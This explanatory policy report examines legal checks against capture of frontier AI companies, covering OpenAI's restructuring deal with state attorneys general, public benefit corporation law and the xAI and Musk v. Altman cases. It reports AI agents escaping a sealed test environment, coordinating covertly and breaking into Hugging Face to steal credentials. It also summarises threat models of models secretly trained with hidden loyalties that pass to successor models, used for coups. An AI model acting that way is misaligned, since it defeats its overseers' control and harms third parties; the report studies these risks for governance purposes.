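# Laws requiring governance checks inside frontier AI companies to prevent their capture

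## What capture of an AI company means and who controls these companies now

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Whoever controls such a company decides what its models learn to do, who may use them, and when to release new ones. Capture means that one person, a small group, an investor, a foreign power or a government gains control of those decisions and uses that control for their own ends.

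Some legal scholars and policy researchers want the law to require AI companies to have internal checks against capture. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), for instance, proposes amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Other proposals borrow from banking, gambling and defense contracting, where regulators already vet owners, directors or both. AI companies wrote most of their current checks themselves.

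### How control runs through a corporation

Founders create a corporation by filing a charter with a state. The charter sets the classes of shares, the votes each share carries, and the powers of the board. Shareholders elect the directors, who act together as the board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves large decisions such as the budget or a sale of the company. The chief executive and other officers run the business and direct the staff.

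Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and those it serves. In an ordinary company, those are mostly the shareholders. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interest, a stated public benefit, and the interests of the people the company affects.

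Votes matter more than money invested because they choose the board, although the two usually go together. Venture capital firms ask for board seats and special shares when they fund a startup, and they often end up with most of the votes. Fan and Nguyen cite NetScaler, where the venture firm Sequoia eventually held 60% and the founder 3%. The founders of the large AI and internet companies have mostly avoided this by writing charters under which votes don't depend on money invested.

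Elon Musk has the firmest control of an AI company. His company xAI had merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, by February 2026 (Wayt, *SpaceX and xAI*, 2026). SpaceX told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public, that Musk would be able to elect the entire board. On June 30 he held 48.4% of the stock and over 85% of the votes, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has more than 60% of the votes, according to the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, used a class of stock with extra votes to keep majority control when the company went public in 2004, according to the business school IMD in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship*. The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX*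 (2026) still lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, among companies with two-tier voting.

OpenAI and Anthropic have stranger arrangements. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI's business but appoints and removes all of the business's directors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. A special share would preserve that power even if the Foundation sold its whole stake, a feature that Bracy (2026) questions in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses four of its seven directors. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.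 Two large investors, Amazon and Google, hold non-voting Anthropic stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Votes determine who sits on the board, but people below the board usually decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety staff assesses each model and makes recommendations, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus leaving such questions to the board. Engineers below the executives start the training runs and have access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained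 model. They can copy or alter a model without winning any votes, so some proposed checks cover passwords and permissions rather than shares.

### Who might capture a company, and what they could do

A founder or chief executive can capture an AI company without a takeover because they already run it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the models that AI companies use internally before release, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and start using it to consolidate power. They might, for example, have it search government networks for security flaws months before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

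In a more ordinary kind of capture, a group of investors could force out a chief executive who was holding back a model for safety reasons and have the successor release it. They could not do this by voting today at OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX or Meta, so they would have to apply pressure through money, computing power or job offers to the staff.

A foreign power might buy a stake, recruit an employee, or threaten an executive's business interests abroad. Its most obvious target is a copy of the model's weights. With the weights, it could remove the safeguards and run the model on its own computers for cyberattacks or weapons research, and the company could not switch the model off.

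The home government has more ways to pressure an AI company than any other potential captor, because it can be the company's customer, regulator and prosecutor at once. It could press a developer to drop its limits on surveillance, then use the model to search citizens' messages and identify the organizers of a protest before it happens. The risk of government capture complicates every legal remedy for the other kinds, because a statute that lets officials appoint directors or veto decisions at an AI company protects the public only if those officials don't want to capture the company themselves.

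### The argument from coups

Legislatures rarely treat the outcome of a shareholder fight as a danger to the state. The main argument for treating AI companies differently comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that seizing or abusing power has always taken many people, including soldiers to hold the streets, police to make arrests and officials to keep the ministries running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that can do their work removes the need for their cooperation, so they can no longer stop the attempt by refusing.

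Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a small group could exploit this. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at a developer could train models to serve that person secretly, and the army or civil service might then adopt those models without knowing. If the models help build their successors, they could pass on the hidden loyalty. A few people could also keep the best system to themselves and use it to do the work of a very large staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers.

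All of these routes except the first run directly through the company that trains the models, and even a head of state who wants a loyal AI workforce needs someone to supply it. Unlike makers of older military technology such as tanks, an AI developer can still influence its product after delivery, because a model keeps whatever dispositions the developer trained into it and often still runs on computers the developer controls.

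*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions step by step, argues that automation weakens two restraints on governments. The first is that governments cannot antagonize their own police and soldiers too much, since those forces might overthrow them or let others do so. The second is protest, because a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect.

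Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar conclude that the refusals that used to come from thousands of people have to come from somewhere else, and that one possible source is rules inside the developer that stop any one person from directing its most capable systems alone. Their argument depends on AI replacing the people who could refuse. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and it is hard to say how complete the replacement would have to be. If an army of drones still needs human mechanics, for example, the mechanics can walk out. But AI may replace people sooner inside the AI companies than in any army. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building better ones.

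### Do competition, employees and existing law already do the job?

An opposing view is that these companies are already constrained enough, and that new checks would add cost and political leverage without adding much safety. This view has considerable merit. A developer that made its models serve its founder's purposes would risk losing customers to several strong rivals, whose models could also help expose or resist the attempt.

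Employees also have power. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Three days later, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Fan and Nguyen. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

The law also sets some limits, even on the government. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled on August 27, 2026, that the US Department of War had retaliated unlawfully by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

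However, the OpenAI episode also shows that staff and investors can undo a check on the chief executive, since they used their power to reverse the board's decision to dismiss him. A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, so it would be wrong to say that the employees overrode a safety decision. The employees had power because OpenAI could not run without them. If models come to do most of the research, a mass resignation will harm a company much less.

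Competition has a different weakness because customers judge only the product they buy. They cannot see what an unreleased model is doing inside the company, and they would struggle to detect a loyalty that a model's trainers had carefully hidden. Rival developers have more expertise than customers but no right to inspect what happens inside the company.

Fiduciary duty and securities rules mostly take effect after the harm is done, and only if someone has the facts and the will to sue. A company whose managers want to resist the government can take it to court, but one that the government already controls will not. Outsiders who might sue in its place know little about the company. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when the law makes it publish so little.

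New public regulation might fill some of these gaps without changing how company boards work. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares what five large developers are asking for. Anthropic wants an agency that can block a dangerous release, while Meta rejects any review before release. The positions it compares concern testing, audits, incident reports and the timing of releases. Such rules would limit what a captured company could put on the market, but they would do much less to limit what its captor could do with the models in private.

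The objection is therefore stronger for 2026 than for later years. A captor today would still need a large human staff and would face close competitors. If automation removes the need for that staff and one company pulls well ahead of the rest, only the law would remain as a constraint, and existing law was not designed for this situation. The case for legislating now depends on how likely those two developments are and how far one trusts the state with the powers it would gain.

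### Voluntary checks and statutory ones

A company can put a governance check in a policy, its bylaws or its charter, but the people who adopted the check can usually amend it. A policy is the easiest to change because the board or the chief executive can do so without anyone else's approval. A charter amendment normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, but this does little to protect a check if the person it is meant to constrain controls both.

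Anthropic's trust is one of the stronger voluntary checks, and changing it requires the agreement of several parties. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, noted that "failsafe" provisions let large majorities of stockholders alter the arrangement. Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would let insiders remove the check without the consent of anyone outside.

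A statutory check binds the company even if its controllers no longer approve of it. Only the legislature can repeal it, and a regulator, an attorney general or a court can enforce it. Some arrangements fall between statutes and a company's own rules. For example, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that sets out powers of the Foundation and its safety committee. No legislature voted on the memorandum, but a company cannot revise such an agreement by itself.

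The main legal tools are these:

- A safety committee of the board oversees safety and may have the power to delay or stop a model's release.
- A public-interest director represents the public on the board and owes the seat to someone other than the shareholders.
- A golden share, usually in a government's hands, carries vetoes or appointment rights far out of proportion to its economic value.
- A limit on founder voting power caps the votes that a share can carry, or ends the extra votes after some years.
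- Approval of owners means that anyone who wants a large stake must first pass a fit-and-proper test, a regulator's check of honesty, competence and finances.
- FOCI mitigation shields a US contractor with access to classified information from foreign ownership, control or influence.
- Access rules determine who inside a company may use, copy or alter its models, and whose agreement they need first.
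- Enforcement of a public benefit promise lets someone, such as an attorney general or a shareholder, go to court when directors neglect the benefit that the charter names.

A company that dislikes one state's rules can try to reincorporate in another, because under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and SpaceX is a Texas one. Americans for Financial Reform accuses both states, along with Nevada, of rewriting their laws in favor of corporate insiders to attract incorporations and the fees they bring. A federal statute would stop companies from avoiding the rules by changing states, but the administration in office would enforce it, even if that administration wanted the company for its own purposes.

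## OpenAI and the attorneys general of Delaware and California

OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Their nonprofit board had full control of the commercial company, and neither employees nor investors had a vote on who ran it. But Altman returned within five days because employees threatened a mass resignation that would have left the directors in control of an almost empty company.

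People still dispute the directors' reasons. According to *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in one of the injury suits against OpenAI, they acted over safety concerns. But this is a plaintiff's account, and it also includes co-founder Ilya Sutskever's accusation that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying." That accusation fits better than safety concerns with the independent review, which blamed a breakdown in trust.

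Dismissal was a clumsy check. A board can't use it to settle a disagreement about one model, and everyone with money or a job at stake has a reason to unite against it. A power to delay a single release threatens staff and investors much less, so they have less reason to fight it. It also helps if someone outside the company, who doesn't depend on its staff staying, can go to court to defend the board's powers. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California provides for both the power to delay a release and outside enforcement.

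### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation free of the nonprofit's control, while the nonprofit would fund causes such as health care and education.

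A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces it even for nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which he signed, cites the statute that gives him this authority. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

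Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Under pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) defended its revised plan, arguing that its mission still guided it and that it had changed its structure because it had to compete with for-profit companies. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for about 20 commitments.

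The attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity. Meta did not begin as a charity, so no attorney general could use charity law to demand a safety committee at the company.

The deal also contains a small example of officials using such leverage for purposes unrelated to AI safety. The first commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the recitals emphasize jobs and tax revenue. Bonta listed this promise among his achievements in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But the powers he gained are modest. Neither he nor Jennings can appoint a director or decide on a release, and they have to persuade a judge before they can force OpenAI to do anything.

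### What OpenAI agreed to

The restructuring left two linked organizations, a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation and a business called OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation alone appoints the business's directors, through its special Class N shares. According to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, the Foundation can also remove directors, and shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% stake to keep a director, removing that director would take about nine in ten of the remaining votes. That would be hard to reach, but a director who kept blocking a very profitable model might unite enough investors to do it.

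The appointment power is the easiest term to enforce, because it is attached to the Foundation's Class N shares. The business also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. But the Foundation can still give up its control, because the appointment power lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to keep them.

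The second main term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, rather than balance it against other interests, as directors of a public benefit corporation usually do. The business's charter bars them from giving any weight to shareholders' financial interests on these issues. A court could enforce this rule against a director, but it would have to work out what the director had considered. A board that approves a risky release will rarely record that it did so for money, and it can nearly always argue that staying ahead of less careful rivals serves the mission.

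The business must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles rather than a legal charter. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes its claim that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this promise would legally bind the business only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't there.

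The Safety and Security Committee started in May 2024 as an advisory group that included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Under the 2025 terms, it remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the business's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its members regularly get. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the business gives the committee a right of approval, so the Foundation could sue if executives ignored it, though most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the business's board.

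OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one Foundation director besides Kolter did not sit on the business's board. Anyone can check this by comparing the two boards' member lists, and California could ask a court to order compliance. A majority of the business's directors must also be independent, which is harder to police because the board itself decides whose outside interests compromise their independence.

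The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the business, or a weakening of the Class N shares. They can't veto the plan, but they can use that time to study it and go to court, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. California must also get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Senior people from the business must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and Foundation directors must be available twice a year.

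Finally, the business must publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress toward its mission. A court could easily enforce the deadline but would struggle to enforce the content, because the terms don't specify what the report must cover.

Disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no fines. Its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although a lawyer at the nonprofit's commercial subsidiary signed for the nonprofit. Outsiders who object to the agreement can do little more than complain to the officials who made it. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, wrote to Bonta in May 2026 to ask him to revisit it.

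Both attorneys general also keep the powers they already had over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if Foundation directors failed to remove someone who was undermining the mission, or if committee members released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. These powers may prove more useful than the memorandum, because the directors' duty to the charity doesn't depend on the deal's wording.

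### What counts as safety and security

The mission-only rule and the committee's right of approval both apply to "safety and security," which the public terms never define. The rule covers everything the committee does, but the committee's job is to oversee safety and security in developing and deploying models, so the definition is circular. The details are in a board resolution of September 15, 2024, and in the contract between the Foundation and the business. OpenAI has published neither, though it must give the contract to Bonta.

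The phrase clearly covers a decision to release a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it may not cover other decisions. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the mission-only rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission. It later asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

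The gap matters most for capture that never reaches the public. If an executive gave a few researchers private use of an unreleased model, the committee could fairly call this a security matter and claim a right of approval. But the strongest measure the memorandum spells out is halting a release, and there would be no release to halt. Kolter's right to information might not help either. He regularly receives what the business's board receives, so executives who hid the arrangement from the board would be hiding it from him too. The Foundation can ask for access to research and staff, but it would first need a reason to ask.

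### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's own testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted his testimony in a September assessment and accepted it as proof that OpenAI was complying with the term on halting releases.

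This is a better result than the board got in 2023. Directors slowed down commercial products and, by Kolter's account, nobody resisted. But outsiders don't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. His description would fit a short wait for missing test results as well as it would fit a serious dispute.

The committee's powers also fit poorly with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company policy that leaves the release decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring. As Not For Private Gain noted, it does not reflect that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation, that the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, or that the committee can stop a release. Kolter's reference to a final review suggests that the committee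 does review models before release, but the written policy still gives the decision to the chief executive. If he approves a model and the committee is slow, badly informed or unsure of its authority, OpenAI will probably release it.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. Under SB 53, developers that break their own framework face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain calls the new policy a watered-down version of the old one, the Preparedness Framework. The new policy lacks the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and it largely applies to models that OpenAI deploys externally. The Preparedness Framework also covers models in internal use, but it does not have the same legal penalties behind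 it.

### Two boards with almost the same members

In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the business's board. The Foundation can dismiss the business's directors, but these nine would have been dismissing themselves. They owe a duty to the mission as Foundation directors, but as directors of the business they have to balance investors' interests, at least outside safety and security. The deal requires annual training on the difference between the two roles.

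Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead banks that are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the deal, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes in Cerebras. These ties make the claim of independent oversight harder to believe, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad safety decision.

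The Foundation has a financial interest of its own, a warrant that entitles it to more shares in the business if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this could make the committee favor speed over caution.

OpenAI met the requirement for a second separate director on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He joined the safety committee and attends the business's board as a non-voting observer. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11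 directors still sit on both boards.

Both descriptions are fair. Two of 11 directors cannot win a vote alone, but Christiano has the expertise to question a safety test and has no obligation to the business's shareholders.

Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation said he would recuse himself in that role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This keeps OpenAI's interests out of the government's testing, but an administration that wanted to stop or hurry a release could still pressure a committee member who works for it.

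Part-time directors need staff to help them oversee the business, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to that work. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and as of September it had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

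Under the memorandum, the business must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the last word if the two disagree. Any shortage of staff would therefore be partly the choice of that board, and nearly all its members run the company they are supposed to oversee.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was meant to be sealed, but the agents found a way out.

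The warning signs began two months before the attack on Hugging Face. From May 12, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and testing resumed on July 7 after a patch. Around 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI's tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. About a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had disclosed it, OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible.

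This was a hard test of the oversight that would have to detect capture, though it was not itself capture, since no one was trying to seize control of OpenAI. Employees made a series of safety and security decisions about an unreleased model, including the decision to resume. Not For Private Gain argues that the nonprofit kept control over these decisions, and rates OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with the mission-only rule. That charge is plausible but unproven, because the rule forbids a preference for profit but not carelessness, and either could explain the decision to resume equally well.

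It is still unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee didn't know it had a reason to use its power to stop the testing. If somebody did, it let the testing continue. Either way, a committee that failed to prevent two months of conspicuous misbehavior by hundreds of agents seems unlikely to catch one executive using a model discreetly.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer to some of this. It published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent investigation, tightened its testing environments and had the committee oversee its inquiry. In August it paused some training and testing of Astra, a model in development, until they met stricter security standards. Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

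On November 16, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the business. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

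The suit rests on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to any company, so Bonta could have brought such a case against a developer with no nonprofit parent and no memorandum. He wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and orders that would change how OpenAI operates (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The orders matter far more than the penalties because investors valued the company at $852 billion in March.

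Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the accusation is true, the regular meetings promised in 2025 have not given him a clear view of the company.

### The missing report and the planned listing

Outsiders see even less. In September, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 commitments. It rated the company fully compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because it had no sign of a breach. The first annual mission report could settle some of these questions, for example by describing the committee's interventions and staff. It was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. It had not appeared by September, and OpenAI does not seem to have published it since.

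A public listing may force OpenAI to disclose more than the memorandum has. OpenAI filed confidential papers for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In August its finance chief told employees it would be public in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI will have to explain to investors in the prospectus who controls the business, and it may also reveal what the committee's contract covers.

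The listing does not have to end the Foundation's control, because the Class N shares keep their rights unless the Foundation agrees to change them. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the committee's contract will survive the listing. If bankers or investors ask the Foundation to give up some of its power over the board, the Foundation must tell the attorneys general 21 days before agreeing. The attorneys general would then have to decide quickly whether to fight a listing that many powerful people were waiting for.

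## Who can enforce a public benefit promise: xAI, Musk v. Altman and Florida's suit

An attorney general cannot use charity law against a developer that has always been a business, even if its charter promises to benefit humanity. Public benefit corporation law governs that promise, and Delaware's version lets very few people sue directors for breaking it.

### What Delaware asks of directors

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of its General Corporation Law, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Almost any benefit qualifies, because the definition covers any positive effect on people or interests other than the stockholders, including artistic, religious and scientific effects.

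Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects. It doesn't set how much weight each must get.

It also protects directors who balance them badly. Directors satisfy their duties if they make an informed decision, have no personal stake in it, and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." If a board released a model despite a worrying safety test, a stockholder who objected would have to show that the directors ignored the test, stood to gain personally, or made a choice that no sensible person would defend. Directors who read the results and released the model because they believed a rival was about to launch something worse would probably win.

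Even a stockholder who won might get no money from the directors. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict.

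These protections are weaker in the most obvious cases of capture. A founder who used the company's models to win an election for himself would have a personal stake in the decision, so he could not claim to be disinterested. He would also owe a duty of loyalty, as in any corporation, but someone with the right to sue would first have to find out what he had done.

The statute requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and makes the assessment itself. It doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outside auditor unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

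### Who can afford to sue

Only stockholders who own enough stock can sue to enforce the balance. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. A patient who would benefit from a PBC's medical research therefore has no claim under the statute if the board abandons that research. The subchapter also gives the attorney general no role.

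In a private PBC, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a PBC listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is the lower one at any listed company worth more than $100 million. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* points out that stockholders in ordinary corporations can bring a derivative suit, meaning a suit on the corporation's behalf, without any minimum holding.

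OpenAI shows how much the listing matters. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) puts its value at more than $850 billion. If every share is worth the same, the thresholds at that valuation are:

| | Stake needed to sue | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a private company | $17 billion | 2% |
| OpenAI as a listed company | $2 million | about 0.0002% |

An employee with $10 million in OpenAI stock cannot sue today unless colleagues and investors holding another $16.99 billion join in. If OpenAI listed its shares, the same employee could sue alone. Anthropic stockholders with $10 million in stock have been able to sue alone since the company went public in November 2026.

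The stockholders who can already sue OpenAI have little reason to. The OpenAI Foundation easily holds enough stock to sue, but most of its directors also sit on the board they would be suing. The Japanese investor SoftBank probably holds enough too, since the Florida Attorney General says it invested $40 billion. But half of that money depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits.

Small stockholders have a similar problem after a listing. If they sue and a court halts a profitable model because the directors neglected the public benefit, their own shares will probably fall. Someone, such as an advocacy group with a rich donor, might buy $2 million of stock purely to bring such a case, but the statute relies on people suing against their own financial interest.

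### Leaving the form

A company can also escape the duty by ceasing to be a PBC. Until 2020, section 363 made this fairly hard by requiring the approval of two-thirds of the stock. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) preserves the section's old heading, which covers certain amendments and mergers and the votes they required. The Delaware General Assembly's 2013 act also made it harder to become a PBC, among other things by giving some objecting stockholders the right to have the company buy their shares at a court-set price.

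The 2020 amendments removed the special votes and the buyout right, which made the form easier to adopt but also easier to abandon. Section 363 now restricts only mergers with nonprofits. Everything else falls under the usual rule for charter amendments, which requires the board's agreement and a simple majority of the voting stock, so one person who controls both can drop the status alone. Some companies may have stronger protection. OpenAI's business, for example, needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission.

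### xAI drops its status

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. Its stated purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." On paper, Nevada law required more of benefit corporations than Delaware law does. xAI had to have an outsider assess its performance every year and publish a report on its public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

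In May 2024 xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status, and with it its legal commitment to a public purpose, according to records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which drew on reporting by CNBC, noted that Musk was in litigation with OpenAI at the time. He was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founders' public purpose.

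Hardly anyone noticed for more than a year. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still named xAI alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen to be a public benefit corporation. Even Musk's lawyer described xAI as one in a court filing that month, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology eventually found the filings. According to the same summary, xAI never published the impact reports expected of it.

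If so, public benefit status had stopped constraining xAI before the company gave it up. Nobody seems to have enforced the duty while it existed, so it would be a mistake to blame the change for anything xAI did later. The amendment was in a public file the whole time, but xAI did not have to announce it or get approval from anyone outside the company.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's case against OpenAI relied on older law. He alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken an agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and enriched themselves in the process. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor. He wanted Altman off the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also sought damages, which The Decoder's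 *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) put at $134 billion.

Musk based his right to sue on the $38 million he had given OpenAI in its first years. Donors usually can't sue over how a charity spends their money, but a donor who gave on definite terms can argue that the gift created a trust and that he may enforce those terms. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions attached. A member of the public who had not donated could not have made the trust argument.

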